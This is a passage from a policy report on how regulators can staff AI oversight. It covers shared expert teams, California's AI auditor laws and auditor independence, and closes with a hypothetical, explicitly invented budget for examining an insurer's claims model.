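| A team shared by several agencies | Rare skills that each agency needs a few weeks a year | Nobody calls the team, or everybody does at once |
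| Contractors and independent auditors | A single difficult examination | They may depend on the companies for other work |

The CFPB's examinations of card lenders show the value of in-house staff, who didn't have to accept a lender's word that no fairer model existed. The risk with shared teams is that agencies won't use them. The department in charge of New York City's hiring law had arranged technical help but didn't use it. Officials need to know enough to recognise when they need help, so even an agency that borrows most of its expertise should have at least one technical employee of its own.

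For frontier models, a state institute makes more sense than a laboratory in every agency. No financial regulator could match the UK AI Security Institute's auditing games and tests of frontier models on its own. However, the institute does research and testing, so another body has to issue an order when a result is worrying. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office can both test a model and take action against its provider, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing. Its scientific panel can also advise national authorities that ask for help.

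The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the Great American AI Act, then a discussion draft in Congress, would require large frontier developers to hire a CAISI-licensed auditor every six months and show the auditor unredacted records. CAISI would receive the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General. It would therefore need enough experts to judge auditors' work, but not enough to audit every developer itself.

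Secondments from AI developers give regulators staff with recent inside knowledge. An engineer who built monitoring systems at a developer last year knows which logs exist and which ones nobody reads. She also has friends there and may want her job back. An agency can reduce this conflict of interest by having her work on cases involving other companies and by also taking people from universities, although specialists in frontier models who have never worked for a frontier developer are getting hard to find.

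A levy on the industry could pay for any of these people. California's plans for AI auditors suggest that it can matter who pays. In August 2025 the state's Government Operations Agency estimated that enrolling auditors and taking reports of their misconduct would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the law, which lets the agency charge auditors enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 25 auditors signed up and shared even the lower amount, each would owe $200,000 a year, which a big accounting firm could afford but a university group probably couldn't. If six frontier developers split the bill instead, each would pay about $0.8 million to $1.7 million a year, a small expense for companies of their size.

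### California's laws on AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed both laws on 9 September 2026. One is meant to identify the best auditors and the other to set minimum rules for the rest. The details below come from the enacted texts, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | "Independent verification organizations", which the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks | A public registry of AI auditors |
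| Who runs it | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency |
| Deadline | Criteria and application rules by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
| Is it compulsory? | No company has to hire one of these organisations | From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering |
| Main independence rule | Payment at market rates, on terms that don't depend on the result | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
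| What the auditor has to report | Its methods, funding changes and governance, to the state every year | Its findings, to the company it audited |

A "covered" audit assesses the controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. An audit that a company commissions purely out of curiosity is not covered.

AB 1405 also bans auditors from assessing systems they helped to design or run, negotiating for a job with the company during the audit, and assigning anyone to the audit who held a relevant position at the company in the previous 12 months. Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill that would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for a year afterwards. The final law lets them join as soon as the audit ends, provided that nobody discussed the job before then. Accountants who follow their own profession's standards are treated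 as meeting the law's independence rules. This benefits large accounting firms and may bring in experienced auditors, but those standards weren't written for audits of neural networks.

The law's best provision requires an auditor to describe in its report anything within the audit's scope that it didn't assess, and any important gap in its evidence or access. A company that kept an auditor away from its unreleased models could no longer cite a clean report that didn't mention this. The law's weakness is that no one has to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor only has to give it to the company, but must keep it for ten years, so an investigator who knows it exists has time to ask for it.

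According to the Assembly committee, Illinois went further with a frontier AI law that requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year and publish a summary of the findings. The law also gives the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency access to the full reports. California regulates auditors instead, and each state could benefit from adding the other's rules.

#### What an assessment does in court

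An assessment under SB 813 has little legal effect. It isn't a licence, and a company isn't liable merely because it falls short of a standard. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the fact that the company underwent an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't decide the case.

An early version of the bill offered companies much more. According to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to volunteer, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by wrongly certified models would have borne the consequences. Legislators were right to drop the presumption while nobody knows how often auditors of frontier models are wrong. But they didn't replace it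 with another incentive, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies may still volunteer for publicity, to reassure customers or in the hope of impressing a jury.

### When the audited company pays

The main argument for independent auditors is that governments don't have enough experts. The Senate Judiciary Committee made this argument in 2025, citing the state's limited resources and expertise, and added that audits create a record of whether a company took reasonable care. An auditor that works for several companies also has a baseline for comparing them, which a regulator on its first visit lacks.

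Industry groups replied that there was hardly anyone to hire. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told the committee that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources. It preferred that companies assess their own systems. This described the field fairly in 2025, but it was an odd argument against the bill, because a registry with rules of conduct could supply one of the missing things. The California Chamber of Commerce made a better point about an early version of SB 813, under which a seven-member commission would have written standards for every use of AI. It doubted that any seven people could know enough about hospitals, banks and power stations. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

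The objection about money is harder to answer. Johnson reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in". She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports.

SB 813 bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor may still soften its findings to win next year's contract. This temptation exists in every kind of auditing, but a financial auditor that loses one client can approach thousands of other companies, while an evaluator of frontier models can approach perhaps half a dozen. If one developer provides a third of the evaluator's income, a harsh report could mean laying off a third of its staff, and the other developers who read the report may be reluctant to hire it.

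Evaluators who rely on access face the same pressure to hold back criticism, even when they aren't paid. Nobody can measure how often they do this, because criticism they decide not to write leaves no record.

The obvious remedy is to let the state choose the auditor, as with embedded evaluators. Companies could pay into a common fund from which the state hires auditors, an idea close to the "pooled funding" in Anthropic's proposal. A smaller change would be to let the company choose its auditor but fix the appointment for, say, four years, and require a public explanation if either side ends it early. The state could also have a second auditor repeat a tenth of the work without telling the first auditor which tenth, so that the first would risk being caught if it were too lenient.

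Auditors can still be useful while companies pay them. A company-paid auditor who signs a false report risks removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General, which is usually more than an employee would risk for writing the same report internally. But a regulator should treat the report like a company's accounts, as a useful starting point that may present the company too favorably. Johnson reports that the governor has asked a group of experts whether California should require evaluators inside the leading developers and set a standard for an adequate audit. If the state makes audits compulsory, it would be a mistake to let companies choose their own auditors.

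### Staffing one examination

Most regulators will never supervise a frontier developer. They are more likely to handle a case like the following hypothetical one, in which all figures are invented.

A state insurance department has 60 employees, one of whom is a data scientist. A consumer group complains that an insurer's claims model makes lower offers to people who seem unlikely to appeal. The insurer denies it. The model is a language model that the insurer downloaded, trained further on old claims and runs on its own computers. The insurer's data has no column for "unlikely to appeal", so the department can't settle the matter from the files alone, and somebody has to examine the model.

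The department gives itself 12 weeks.

| Weeks | Work | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write down the question, order the insurer to preserve the model and records, agree on access | Lead examiner, lawyer |
| 3–5 | Read claim files, interview adjusters, change one detail at a time in old claims and compare the offers | Lead examiner, data scientist |
| End of 5 | Decide whether the department still needs to look inside the model | Lead examiner |
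| 6–9 | Build and test probes, train copies of the model | Two contractors, with the data scientist |
| 10–11 | Confirm any lead on the unaltered model, and let the insurer reply | Data scientist, outside reviewer |
| 12 | Write the findings | Lead examiner, lawyer |

The lawyer's first letter has to be specific. In it, the lawyer should ask for the version of the model that made the disputed offers and, for comparison, the model as it was before the insurer trained it. The lawyer should also ask for the claim files, a record of who later appealed, and permission to set the whole prompt, read activations and train copies. A locked-down computer at the insurer's office is enough for this work, so the department doesn't need to take the model away.

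The tests in weeks 3 to 5 may be enough. Suppose the data scientist runs 300 old claims twice, the second time adding a sentence in which the claimant mentions a previous appeal. The offer rises in 60 cases, falls in 20 and stays the same in the rest. If the sentence made no difference, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The department would have good evidence that the threat of an appeal affects the model's offers, and could stop testing.

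The regulator may want to investigate further, because most claimants don't mention appeals. The model could be predicting whether they will appeal from their spelling or from signs that English isn't their first language, in which case the insurer may also have a discrimination problem. The contractors could train a probe on the model's activations for past claimants who did and didn't appeal, and use it to pick out the claims where the model seems to predict no appeal. The data scientist would then look for what those claims have in common, edit it and see whether the offers change. She would use the probe only to decide what to edit, and the evidence in any case against the insurer would come from testing her edits on the model in actual use.

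| Role | Source | Days | Cost per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead examiner | Department | 50 | $600 | $30,000 |
| Lawyer | Department | 20 | $800 | $16,000 |
| Data scientist | Department | 40 | $800 | $32,000 |
| Security engineer | Borrowed from the state's technology office | 8 | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Two specialists in model internals | Contract | 40 | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Reviewer who checks their method | Contract, from a different organisation | 5 | $2,800 | $14,000 |
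| **Total** | | **163** | | **$220,000** |

The two specialists do a quarter of the work and account for more than half of the cost. Their contract should let the department cancel after week 5, which would save $134,000, including the reviewer's fee. It should also require them to disclose any work for the insurer or its suppliers. The department itself should choose the question and the claims to test, and decide whether the insurer broke the law, since a contractor who made those decisions would in effect be the regulator.

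Hiring the two specialists permanently would be a waste for this department. They would cost $1 million a year, or $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads. A contractor would charge $120,000 per examination, so the department would need nine a year before hiring was cheaper. But ten states that each need one examination a year could share the specialists for $100,000 per state. With 220 working days a year, two people could just about complete ten examinations.

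The plan depends on the insurer having the model. If the insurer rents one from a frontier developer, as many do, it can't hand over activations or let anyone train a copy, and a state insurance department may have no authority over the developer. The examination would then have to end with the tests in week 5, unless the insurer's contract with the developer gives regulators access to the model. Insurance departments could require such a clause now, before insurers sign the contracts.
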